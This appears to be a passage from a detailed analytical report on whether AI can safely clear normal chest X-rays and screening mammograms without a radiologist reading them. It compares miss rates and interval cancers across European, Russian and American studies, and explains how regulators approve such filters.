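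In the 2023 Danish study, the radiologists had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones in their original reports, compared with 99.1% and 99.8% for ChestLink. But ChestLink also flagged 72% of the normal X-rays for a radiologist to review, while the radiologists had called only 8% of them abnormal. The researchers say the comparison isn't meaningful, since a radiologist could probably match the AI by flagging as freely. They also think 72.3% underestimates the radiologists' ability to detect abnormal X-rays, because 190 of the 299 that the radiologists missed had only minor findings, which these hospitals don't routinely report.

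Nor would the filter have prevented the radiologists' 39 critical misses, because it only removes X-rays from their list.

The 2024 study made a fairer comparison by setting the AI's cut-off so that it missed as many remarkable X-rays as the reports had. A radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it was the AI's or a colleague's. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a miss was critical if the radiologist would have called the referring doctor at once, checked whether the doctor already knew, or recommended follow-up imaging. It was clinically significant if the radiologist would have expected some other action, and insignificant if the radiologist would have expected none.

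| Severity of the miss | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The AI made nearly twice as many critical misses as the radiologists, and only that difference was statistically significant. Plesner suggests that radiologists interpret an X-ray in light of the patient's situation, information the AI does not have. Radiologists may also deliberately leave trivial findings out of a report, and these omissions would count here as insignificant misses.

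An AI that clears X-rays therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. In this study, the AI made no more critical misses than the radiologists' reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. At that cut-off, it would miss about 57 remarkable X-rays. A quarter of those misses would be critical, compared with about one in 11 of the radiologists' misses.

The mistakes also differed from case to case. The AI missed a 67-year-old woman's tumor at 98.0% sensitivity but caught it at 99.0%. The tumor resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, but a radiologist had sent her for a CT scan because of it. In a 30-year-old woman, the AI caught enlarged lymph nodes at every cut-off, while her radiologist had missed them in the report.

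### Larger studies in British hospitals

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) report a year-long silent trial of a different commercial AI at five NHS sites. The AI processed X-rays in the background, and nobody acted on its results. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. For 18.5% of all the X-rays, the AI and the radiologist both reported a normal result.

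That leaves about 750 X-rays that the AI classified as normal but the reports did not. Storey and colleagues had used software to sort the written reports into normal and abnormal. When experts reviewed the disagreements, they attributed 412 to errors by this software and judged 31 to be clinically significant misses by the AI, mostly subtle findings or ones hidden behind other structures.

The published miss rate of 0.05% is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays, including the four-fifths that the AI did not clear. Among the X-rays it did clear, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, which is the more relevant figure for a patient whose X-ray the AI reported as normal.

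Neither percentage gives the share of serious disease that the AI misses. To calculate that share, someone would also have to grade the findings on the 50,661 X-rays that the AI flagged, which is far more work than reviewing a few hundred disagreements. An AI can miss a large share of cases and still have a high negative predictive value. In a sample of 346 chest X-rays described in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, an AI missed one of four collapsed lungs but had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for this condition.

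Sonam Vadera and colleagues in Birmingham compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 past chest X-ray reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Of these X-rays, 37,048 were normal according to the past reports, and ChestLink reported 9,821 as normal, about 12% of the total. Its result differed from the past report in 426 cases. The difference was clinically significant in 15 of them, or 0.15% of the X-rays ChestLink reported as normal. Here too, software had labeled the past reports.

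The Birmingham team has since given figures for a larger set of X-rays. The work appeared in a journal supplement as Kale, Vadera and colleagues (2025), *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs*. In *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview with the manufacturer, Oxipit, Kale says ChestLink cleared just under 15,000 of 140,000 X-rays from 2018, which would have removed 10.5% of the workload. About 4% of its results disagreed with the reports, but this fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed them. If these are percentages of the cleared X-rays, about 150 were abnormal, though Kale doesn't say in the interview how many were serious.

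### Half a million screening X-rays in Moscow

The largest prospective study took place in Moscow in 2024, among adults having routine check-ups. Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, ran three AI products, set to maximum sensitivity, on 575,549 chest images. The products labelled 54.8% of the images normal, a far larger share than in the hospital studies. The researchers put clinically significant errors at 0.05%, again as a share of all images, which works out to 0.09% of the 315,491 cleared images.

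Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025), in *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, examined all 411 known misses:

- 188 infiltrates, which are hazy areas that can indicate pneumonia or tuberculosis
- 78 nodules or other spots, 12 of them larger than 10 mm
- 24 other significant findings, including fluid around the lung and cavities within it
- 121 insignificant findings, mostly healed fractures and calcium deposits

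Some of the abnormalities the AI missed were easy to see. It marked nothing on the X-ray of a 28-year-old who had a shadow 103 mm across, a fever, a productive cough and crackling sounds in the right lung. Of the 188 patients with missed infiltrates, 161 had respiratory symptoms or abnormal lung sounds. Bazhin and his colleagues argue that such patients should have a diagnostic X-ray, read by a radiologist, instead of being in a screening queue. In 68% of the significant misses, the patient's record contained something that might have helped, such as an earlier scan showing the same nodule. In nine cases, an AI had marked the infiltrate on the patient's previous X-ray.

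A hospital could therefore reduce misses without changing the AI by limiting which patients the filter handles. It could also add a second AI and clear only the X-rays that both classify as normal. In *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), other products reexamined the 411 misses and caught 130 of them, including 74 of the 290 significant ones. One product caught about 36% of the misses it received and another caught none of its 53, so the benefit depends heavily on the choice of product. The researchers estimate that a second AI could reduce the number of cleared X-rays by 15% to 20%.

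### More careful checking finds more misses

The next table divides serious misses by cleared X-rays in each study.

| Study | How researchers checked the cleared X-rays | X-rays cleared | Serious misses | Per 10,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 2023 | Three radiologists reread all of them | 130 | 1 | 77 |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, cautious cut-off | Three radiologists reread all of them | 314 | 4 | 127 |
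| Birmingham, 82,761 reports | Comparison with reports | 9,821 | 15 | 15 |
| Storey and colleagues | Comparison with reports, expert review of disagreements | 12,422 | 31 | 25 |
| Moscow | Comparison with radiologists' readings, expert review | 315,491 | 290 | 9 |

The two studies in which experts reread every X-ray found five serious misses among 444 cleared X-rays, or 1.1%. The two British studies found 46 among 22,243, or 0.2%. The higher rate is based on only five misses, and the studies defined "serious" differently. If we count only one of the Dutch misses, the one that all three radiologists called urgent, the total falls from five to two, and chance could explain the remaining difference between the rates.

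But comparing AI results with radiologists' reports is likely to miss some errors. If the radiologist overlooked the same nodule as the AI, the two agree and nobody looks again. The same happens if software mislabels an abnormal report as normal and the AI also classifies the X-ray as normal. Storey and colleagues' experts could correct only the labeling errors that caused disagreements.

Treating radiologists' reports as correct can also make a filter look less useful than it is. If Plesner and colleagues had done so in their 2023 study, nearly 300 abnormal X-rays that the original reports missed would have counted as normal. ChestLink flagged almost all of them, so its measured specificity would have been roughly 17% instead of 28%.

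An earlier Finnish study of ChestLink has the same weakness. Oxipit reports that ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% on 9,579 X-rays from primary care. Schalekamp and colleagues argue that the results were biased because software had labeled the original reports and experts reviewed only the disagreements.

### Why the share removed ranges from 15% to 99.8%

Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies in January 2026 and found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). They report that AI removed an average of 42.3% of X-rays (range 15.0% to 99.8%).

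Part of this range comes from differences in the mix of patients. At visa screening centers in the United Arab Emirates, only 1.5% of 1.3 million X-rays were abnormal, and the AI cleared 71.5% of all the X-rays. In most of the hospital studies, AI cleared between 15% and 30%. The AI at the visa centers missed 749 abnormal X-rays, which was 3.8% of the abnormal ones but only eight in every 10,000 it cleared.

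Other differences come from the review itself. For the 2023 Danish study, it lists the share of normal X-rays that the AI cleared (28%) instead of the share of all X-rays (8.5%). It lists 53% for the Dutch study, but the AI cleared 19% of the X-rays at the cautious cut-off and 45% at the default one. The review describes its 42.3% as a weighted average, but the figure equals the plain average of the 12 results in its table, so a set of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by size would give about 77%, a figure determined almost entirely by three very large studies.

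The highest figure, 99.8%, is for an Indian system. Its developers, Subramanian, Jaikumar and colleagues (2025), report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a negative predictive value of 99.9% in *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays*. The review instead gives it a sensitivity of 66.7%, on a list where only 0.3% of X-rays are abnormal. The developers' figures would imply that very roughly a fifth were abnormal, so the system could correctly report about 80% as normal. Their paper also describes a collection of 5.0 million X-rays, but the numbers in its tables of patients by age and sex add up to 6.0 million.

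The review's specificity of 94.8% is even less useful for planning, because its confidence interval runs from 53.0% to 99.7%. The estimate includes a specificity of 100% for the Moscow trial, which means no false alarms among the 260,058 images the AI flagged. That would be surprising for products set to flag as much as possible. Bazhin and colleagues describe specificity as unimportant in that trial, so the review probably counted every flagged image as abnormal. This would also inflate the trial's listed sensitivity of 99.9%. If 1% to 20% of the people screened had a significant abnormality, which is the prevalence range the review gives, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity between 95.0% and 99.7%.

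Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice. Several of these researchers also ran the Moscow trial, which the group rated as having a low risk of bias. They rated the 2023 Danish study as having a high risk, partly because its patients did not represent the general population. That objection is fair for a filter used in screening, but less so for one used in a hospital.

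### What happens in live use

Companies have installed AI that labels chest X-rays as normal, but people may still read every X-ray. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) studied a system that assessed X-rays requested by family doctors at two NHS trusts. It labelled 20% of 4,654 X-rays "high confidence normal", 36 of them wrongly. The researchers considered none of these errors clinically significant. The trusts used the system as decision support, so its label was not the final report. Subramanian and colleagues also describe their system, which has processed about 2,000 X-rays a day across 17 Indian healthcare systems, as a tool that helps radiologists make decisions. In Moscow, radiologists read every image and the AI had no effect on care.

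There seem to be no published results from a hospital where nobody reads the chest X-rays that AI has cleared. Kale said that going straight to full deployment in Birmingham "might be a step too far at this point" and wanted to run the AI silently first. He also warned that an error rate that looks small at one hospital would affect many people across the NHS, and that the AI might perform differently in cities with different patients.

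Silent trials, like simulations, can't measure how radiologists would read the remaining list or what doctors would do with an AI's normal report. Nash and colleagues propose letting doctors ask for a radiologist to review any X-ray the AI has cleared. If doctors did this for half of the cleared X-rays, a filter that removed 15% of the list would save only about half as much work as it would without the option, though radiologists might catch some of the AI's misses.

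### Whether chest X-rays still need a radiologist

RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes a debate at the society's 2025 annual meeting between two Philadelphia radiologists over whether AI can report chest X-rays alone. Saurabh Jha argued that doctors no longer use chest X-rays to make diagnoses, so reporting them no longer takes a medical degree and AI can do it alone. Warren Gefter replied that current AI is not accurate, reliable, trustworthy or comprehensive enough to work without a radiologist. In an informal poll, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

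Jha's side can point out that human reading is imperfect and not always available. The Danish reports missed 6.5% of critical X-rays. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, an AI report within minutes might be better than a radiologist's report a month later. AI can also come close to radiologists at writing whole reports. In a large study included in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers accepted 70.5% of the AI's chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. They found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of the AI's reports and 17.8% of the radiologists'.

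Jha's premise is harder to defend. Doctors may rely on CT for the diagnosis, but they often order the scan because an X-ray was abnormal, as happened with the Danish woman with the tumor. A normal X-ray also needs interpreting. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks clear. A radiologist who reads the request form can recommend the scan, and so can the doctor who ordered the X-ray, but an AI that processes only the image can't.

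Amy Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford whom RSNA asked to assess the debate, agreed more with Gefter. She estimated that 15% to 20% of AI-written reports contain something unsupported, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never took place. When she compared four AI models, radiologists found 28% to 67% of their reports acceptable, depending on the model. She expected developers to solve the problem of invented statements very soon, but objected that AI struggles with rare and subtle findings and can't take legal responsibility for what it reports.

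Invented statements are a reason not to let AI write every report, but they matter much less for a filter, which issues a standard report for X-rays it judges normal and sends the rest to a radiologist. The objection about rare and subtle findings applies fully to a filter, because those are the findings it is most likely to miss. A hospital could therefore reject fully autonomous reporting and still let AI clear one X-ray in ten, a narrower use that the poll did not ask about.

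## Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening allows a more rigorous test of a filter than chest X-rays do, because biopsies confirm the cancers that screening finds and cancer registries record many of those it misses. Studies of AI in working screening programs include AITIC in Spain, MASAI in Sweden, a before-and-after comparison in Denmark, GEMINI in Scotland and PRAIM in Germany. The table orders these five by how much each design reduces human review of images with low AI scores.

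| Study | Human readers of a low-scoring image under the AI design | Readers it actually had | Readings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITIC | None | Two | 63.6% |
| MASAI | One | One | 44.2% |
| Denmark | One | One | 33.5% |
| GEMINI | One | Two | Up to 31% |
| PRAIM | Two | Two | None |

Of the five, only AITIC tested rule-out, and even there two radiologists read every mammogram.

### The Córdoba trial

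*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compared two strategies in the same 31,301 women, who attended screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara, a commercial system, scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The counts below come from OncoDaily's article of the same title.

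| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%) and recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%). This exceeded the 5% relative increase in recalls that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. By Fan and colleagues' ratios, the extra recalls were still worthwhile. The AI strategy made about 190 more false recalls and found 30 more cancers, or about six false recalls per extra cancer, which is below the European ratio's maximum of 111.

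The two strategies together found 252 cancers, but not the same ones.

| | Found by both | Found only by the standard strategy | Found only by the AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,917 examinations that the AI cleared | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 11,384 examinations on the remaining list | 174 | 13 | 54 |

The standard readers found 11 cancers among the examinations that the AI cleared, about one per 1,800 examinations. These were 5.6% of all the cancers they found. Most were subtle. For ten of the 11 (91%), only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026).

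ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, compares these 11 cancers with the 54 that only the AI strategy found. That comparison makes the AI strategy look better than it should, because it leaves out another 13 cancers that the strategy missed on examinations its radiologists did read. A fair comparison is between all 24 missed cancers and the 54.

Some of this disagreement is chance, because two pairs of radiologists reading the same images will never find exactly the same cancers. But if it were all chance, each pair should find about as many cancers that the other missed. On the remaining list, the radiologists with AI support found 54 cancers that the standard readers missed, while the standard readers found 13 that they missed, so the support very probably helped. That was a gain of 41 cancers, but rule-out missed 11, leaving a net gain of 30. A program with the same AI support in which radiologists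 read every case might have found up to 239 cancers instead of 228.

### Results for 2D and 3D mammograms

Of the 31,301 women, 13,968 had tomosynthesis (3D mammography) and the rest had 2D mammograms. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

| | 2D | 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Readings saved | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Change in cancers found | +1.6 per 1,000 | Roughly none |
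| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Roughly none |
| Cancers that standard readers found among cleared examinations | 2 | 9 |
| Cleared examinations per such cancer | About 5,400 | About 1,000 |

Nearly all of the gain in detection came from 2D mammograms, while nearly all of the loss from rule-out came from 3D ones. If the AI were equally likely to clear a cancer on either type, a split at least as uneven as the observed two to nine would occur about 3% of the time. The difference may be real, but it needs confirming. A program that uses 3D mammography should probably start with a lower cut-off than the one used in Córdoba.

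The 3D results also show that similar totals can hide a loss for some women. The AI strategy found about as many cancers as the standard one, but it missed nine in women whom the AI had cleared. Its radiologists made up for these by finding about 11 more cancers than the standard strategy did among the other women, who remained on the list.

The AI's marks on 2D images are a likelier explanation for the higher recall rate than the higher prevalence of cancer on the remaining list, though the trial did not test the two separately. At least 2.1% of the women on that list had cancer, compared with 0.8% of all the women screened, and radiologists recalled about 15% of the list. Readers who respond to higher prevalence should lower their threshold for recall. But the filter shortened the 3D list just as much, and recalls from 3D images did not rise.

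### Benefits and limits of the paired design

Each woman had both strategies, so differences between groups of women cannot explain the results. Researchers can also identify the individual cancers that would have been missed because of a filter, which they can't do in a randomized trial because each woman gets only one strategy.

The trial's design also protected the women. If the AI cleared a woman with cancer, two radiologists still looked at her mammogram. They found cancer in 11 such women, who did not have to wait for symptoms. But the design also means the trial can't show how many interval cancers rule-out would have caused, because the standard readers caught cancers that might have become interval cancers under the AI strategy, and vice versa. Neither strategy's count of detected cancers includes those that both missed.

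A Norwegian simulation from 2026 suggests a similar trade-off, with about 70% fewer readings but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found being missed. A program that uses double reading can cut its readings by more than half only if no human reads some of the images. Where screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, a loss of 2.7% means between one and two missed cancers per 10,000 women screened. As with other simulations, the readings came from radiologists who had the full list of cases.

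### One radiologist for the low scores

MASAI is the largest randomized trial of AI in breast screening. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues deliberately let readers in the AI group see the scores. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, they expected that knowing the risk would make radiologists stricter on low-scoring images and more lenient on high-scoring ones. They hoped the effect of prevalence on readers would then benefit the program.

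The interim analysis gives results for each range of scores in the AI group.

| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the images that scored 1 to 7, screening would have found 238 cancers instead of 244, and the reduction in readings would have been about 81% instead of 44%. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading these images for each cancer they found in them.

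Radiologists recalled 440 women with AI scores of 1 to 9, and 114 of them had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A filter based only on the image would give these women a normal result, so a clinic that uses one needs a separate way to act on symptoms.

The trial screened 53,043 women with AI support and 52,872 with standard reading. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the standard group (5.0 per 1,000), according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The difference is too large to attribute to chance. The share of false positives was about the same in both groups. A single Swedish center did all the reading, using one AI system and images from one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

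The Capital Region of Denmark tested full rule-out before it introduced AI, using the simulation described earlier, in which AI alone handled the lowest- and highest-scoring images. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports 62.6% fewer readings and 25.1% fewer false positives in that simulation, with no unacceptable loss of sensitivity. In live use, the region still had one senior radiologist read each low-scoring image. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared women screened before and after the region introduced AI.

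| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers found | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Median time since previous screening | 845 days | 993 days |

The last row weakens the case for a gain in detection. The detection rate rose by 18%, but women in the AI period had also gone 18% longer without screening, which gave more cancers time to grow. The delay could account for much of the increase. It can't easily explain the fall in false positives, so that result is more convincing. A single reader makes fewer false recalls than two, and the low scores may also have reassured that reader.

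### AI as the second reader in Scotland

In GEMINI, the first radiologist would still read every image, and the AI would replace only the second. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) studied 10,889 women in the Aberdeen region, all of whom had routine double reading. In the live part of the study, radiologists looked again at the mammogram of any woman whom the AI had flagged but the two readers had not recalled. They reviewed 1,345 mammograms, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine reading.

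The other part simulated using the AI as second reader whenever it agreed with the first radiologist that a woman did not need to be recalled. De Vries and colleagues assessed 17 workflows, including each use of the AI alone and both together. Three of them separate the effect of reducing human readings from the effect of reviewing cases again.

| Use of AI | Change in readings | Change in cancers found | Change in recalls |
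|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader when it agrees on "normal" | −37% | None | −12.2% |
| Extra look at cases it flags | +6% | +10.4% | +11.3% |
| Both (the main design) | −31% | +10.4% | −0.8% |

Radiologists found all the additional cancers in the extra reviews. Replacing the second reader saved work and reduced recalls. The saving is 31% if one radiologist does each extra review and 19% if three do.

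About a tenth of the examinations fell outside the AI's intended use, so the saving across all women attending would be smaller. Kheiron, which made the AI, employed some of the authors, though the analysis took place in a workspace separate from the company. A French simulation from 2026 also kept the first reader and found that AI could make 77% of second readings unnecessary. If every image is read twice, that is at most about 38% of all readings.

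### Double reading with AI in Germany

In the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, so the AI removed no cases from human review. Each radiologist could choose, case by case, whether to use Vara's AI, which tagged some examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they were about to pass an examination it had rated highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI and 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were similar.

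The adjustment matters because the radiologists' choices about when to use AI biased the comparison. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before choosing, and some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis to correct for this, giving most weight to the kinds of cases that radiologists read about equally often with and without AI. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The correction held up in many checks, but it accounts for more than half of the reported difference, and a randomized trial would not have needed it.

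The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses in women whose examinations a radiologist had been about to judge normal. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The gain in detection would have fallen from 17.6% to 16.7%, while recalls would have been 15.0% lower than without AI, instead of 2.5% lower. Here too, the extra detections came from the AI's help with suspicious images, while rule-out would have reduced reading and recalls.

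Leaving tagged examinations unread would have avoided 3,022 false recalls over the whole study and missed 45 cancers, or 67 false recalls avoided per cancer missed. That is fewer than the 111 or 162 that Fan and colleagues' ratios require. By that standard, rule-out is worthwhile only if the program also values the radiologists' time or uses it to find cancers elsewhere. Vara employs some of the study's authors, and its certified filter developed from this kind of tagging.

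### Cancers among the low-scoring images

These studies give several direct counts of what human readers found among images that an AI considered normal.

| | Low-scoring examinations | Who read them | Cancers found | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITIC, 2D | About 10,800 | Two radiologists without AI | 2 | 1.9 |
| AITIC, 3D | About 9,100 | Two radiologists without AI | 9 | 9.8 |
| MASAI, interim | 30,464 | One radiologist who saw the score | 6 | 2.0 |
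| PRAIM, no AI in use | 107,164 | Two radiologists who did not use the AI viewer | 25 | 2.3 |
| PRAIM, AI in use | 154,891 | Two radiologists, at least one using the AI viewer | 20 | 1.3 |

For 2D mammograms, the programs had similar counts of about two cancers per 10,000 cleared examinations, although they used different products and cut-offs. This rate is slightly lower than that of the earlier illustrative breast filter, which cleared one cancer in every 3,600 examinations.

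In the two PRAIM rows, radiologists using the AI viewer found about half as many cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations as their colleagues did. The visible "normal" tag may have made them miss cancers, as it did in the reader study by Taib and colleagues. But they recalled slightly more of the women with tagged examinations (1.2% against 1.1%), so they don't seem to have accepted the tag without checking the images. The radiologists chose when to use the viewer, and the numbers of cancers are small, so the difference in detection may have another cause.

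All of these are minimum figures. A cancer that the AI scored low and the radiologists also overlooked appears in none of the rows.

### Why interval cancers decide the matter

Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists miss are found later, when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. Counting interval cancers is therefore the only way to detect these shared misses, and it would be the main way to detect any misses if radiologists actually stopped reading the scans that the AI ruled out.

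Interval cancers also help researchers judge whether a rise in detection is useful. If a program finds more cancers at screening but just as many turn up between screenings, the additional cancers may be ones that did not need to be found. Some ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, would never have harmed the woman, and finding it leads to needless treatment. In every study that reports both, AI increased the detection of DCIS by a larger percentage than the detection of invasive cancer. In PRAIM, AI found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, but DCIS made up 0.6 of that increase, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. In AITIC, the AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ and 10% more invasive cancers.

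MASAI is the only one of the five studies with results on interval cancers from randomized groups. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it aimed to do. It did not establish a decrease, although ecancer reports one as a finding.

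An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* argues that the AI also caught dangerous tumors earlier, since fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59). However, the same cancer can be included in more than one of these counts, and none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance.

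The AI group's higher sensitivity, 80.5% against 73.8%, is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If AI had found its 76 additional cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other additional cancers would presumably either have appeared at a later screening, in which case finding them earlier may still have helped, or never have appeared. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

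### How large a trial of rule-out would have to be

A radiologist read every image in MASAI, so its interval cancer rate is weak evidence about a filter, which would leave some images unread. The six cancers found among women with scores of 1 to 7 can be used to estimate a filter's effect on that rate. If nobody had read those women's images and all six cancers had become interval cancers, the rate would have risen by 0.15 per 1,000 women, from 1.55 to about 1.70, still below the rate with standard double reading.

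A trial could easily miss such an increase. To detect a rise from 1.55 to 1.70 per 1,000 women with the usual 80% probability, researchers would need more than a million women in each group. They would need fewer if they randomized only women with low scores, half to a human reading and half to none, because the comparison would then exclude interval cancers in high-scoring women. The problem would show up sooner with 3D mammography. The nine cancers cleared in Córdoba come to 0.64 per 1,000 women, about four times the Swedish figure.

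Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure because, as in England, many are invisible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw nothing suspicious in 69% of them, even with hindsight. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers judged that 17% of 46 interval cancers after 3D screening had been missed and that 41% had shown no sign.

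Better software may not help a filter catch the cancers that radiologists already miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, did not improve (44.5%, against 45.0%). An upgrade like this would still make a filter less likely to clear cancers that radiologists find today.

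### Single reading in the United States

MASAI, the Danish program and GEMINI all save work by dropping a second reading. Their results don't transfer directly to American programs, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. With a single reader, only rule-out reduces the number of images to read.

Rule-out would also work differently with single reading. In Córdoba, two radiologists with AI support read the remaining list, and they found more additional cancers than the filter lost. A single radiologist might add fewer. But a single radiologist would also have missed some of the 11 cancers that the filter cleared. Ten of the 11 were found by only one of the two standard readers, so one reader alone would have found about six on average. Compared with single reading, rule-out would therefore have lost about six cancers instead of 11.

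RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* notes that American radiologists recall more women than European ones, so a filter could spare more healthy women a false alarm in the United States. American women also tend to be screened more often, which gives a missed cancer less time to grow before the next mammogram. But American clinics mostly use 3D mammography, on which the AI in Córdoba wrongly cleared the most cancers.

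PRISM, a large randomized trial under way in the United States, compares radiologists reading screening mammograms with and without AI support. It should show whether AI helps a single reader find more cancers. A radiologist reads every mammogram in both groups, so the trial will not test rule-out.

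## Getting approval to leave the human out

Regulators approve a medical device for an intended use, which the manufacturer has to state. For AI that reads images, the intended use covers the kind of image, the patients, and what happens to the AI's answer. Regulators can therefore approve software to move a scan up the queue but not to remove it, even if both decisions use the same score.

In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a product that looks for seven urgent findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and moves suspected emergencies to the top of the list (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*, 2025). A hospital could use the same output to leave all the unflagged scans unread, but the FDA has not cleared it for that. The evidence for the current use would not support the new one, because accuracy on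 seven urgent findings does not show how many unflagged scans contain some other disease.

Radiologists in the PRAIM study used AI from Vara, a German company whose software has had several successive intended uses. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026) gives the dates of the last two.

| Intended use | People who read a mammogram that the AI considers clearly normal |
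|---|---|
| Decision support, as in PRAIM | Two |
| Independent second reader (certified October 2025) | One |
| Autonomous triage, which is rule-out (certified September 2026) | None |

### ChestLink and Vara in Europe

A manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the European Union. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organization called a notified body first checks the evidence. EU law sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis is normally in Class IIa, but it is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

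ChestLink and Vara's filter are both in Class IIb. The class does not show whether a human is involved, since The Next Web reports that Vara's earlier certifications were also in Class IIb. The wording of a certificate may not show it either. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, ChestLink's certificate describes a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting". To find out, a hospital has to check the full statement of intended use.

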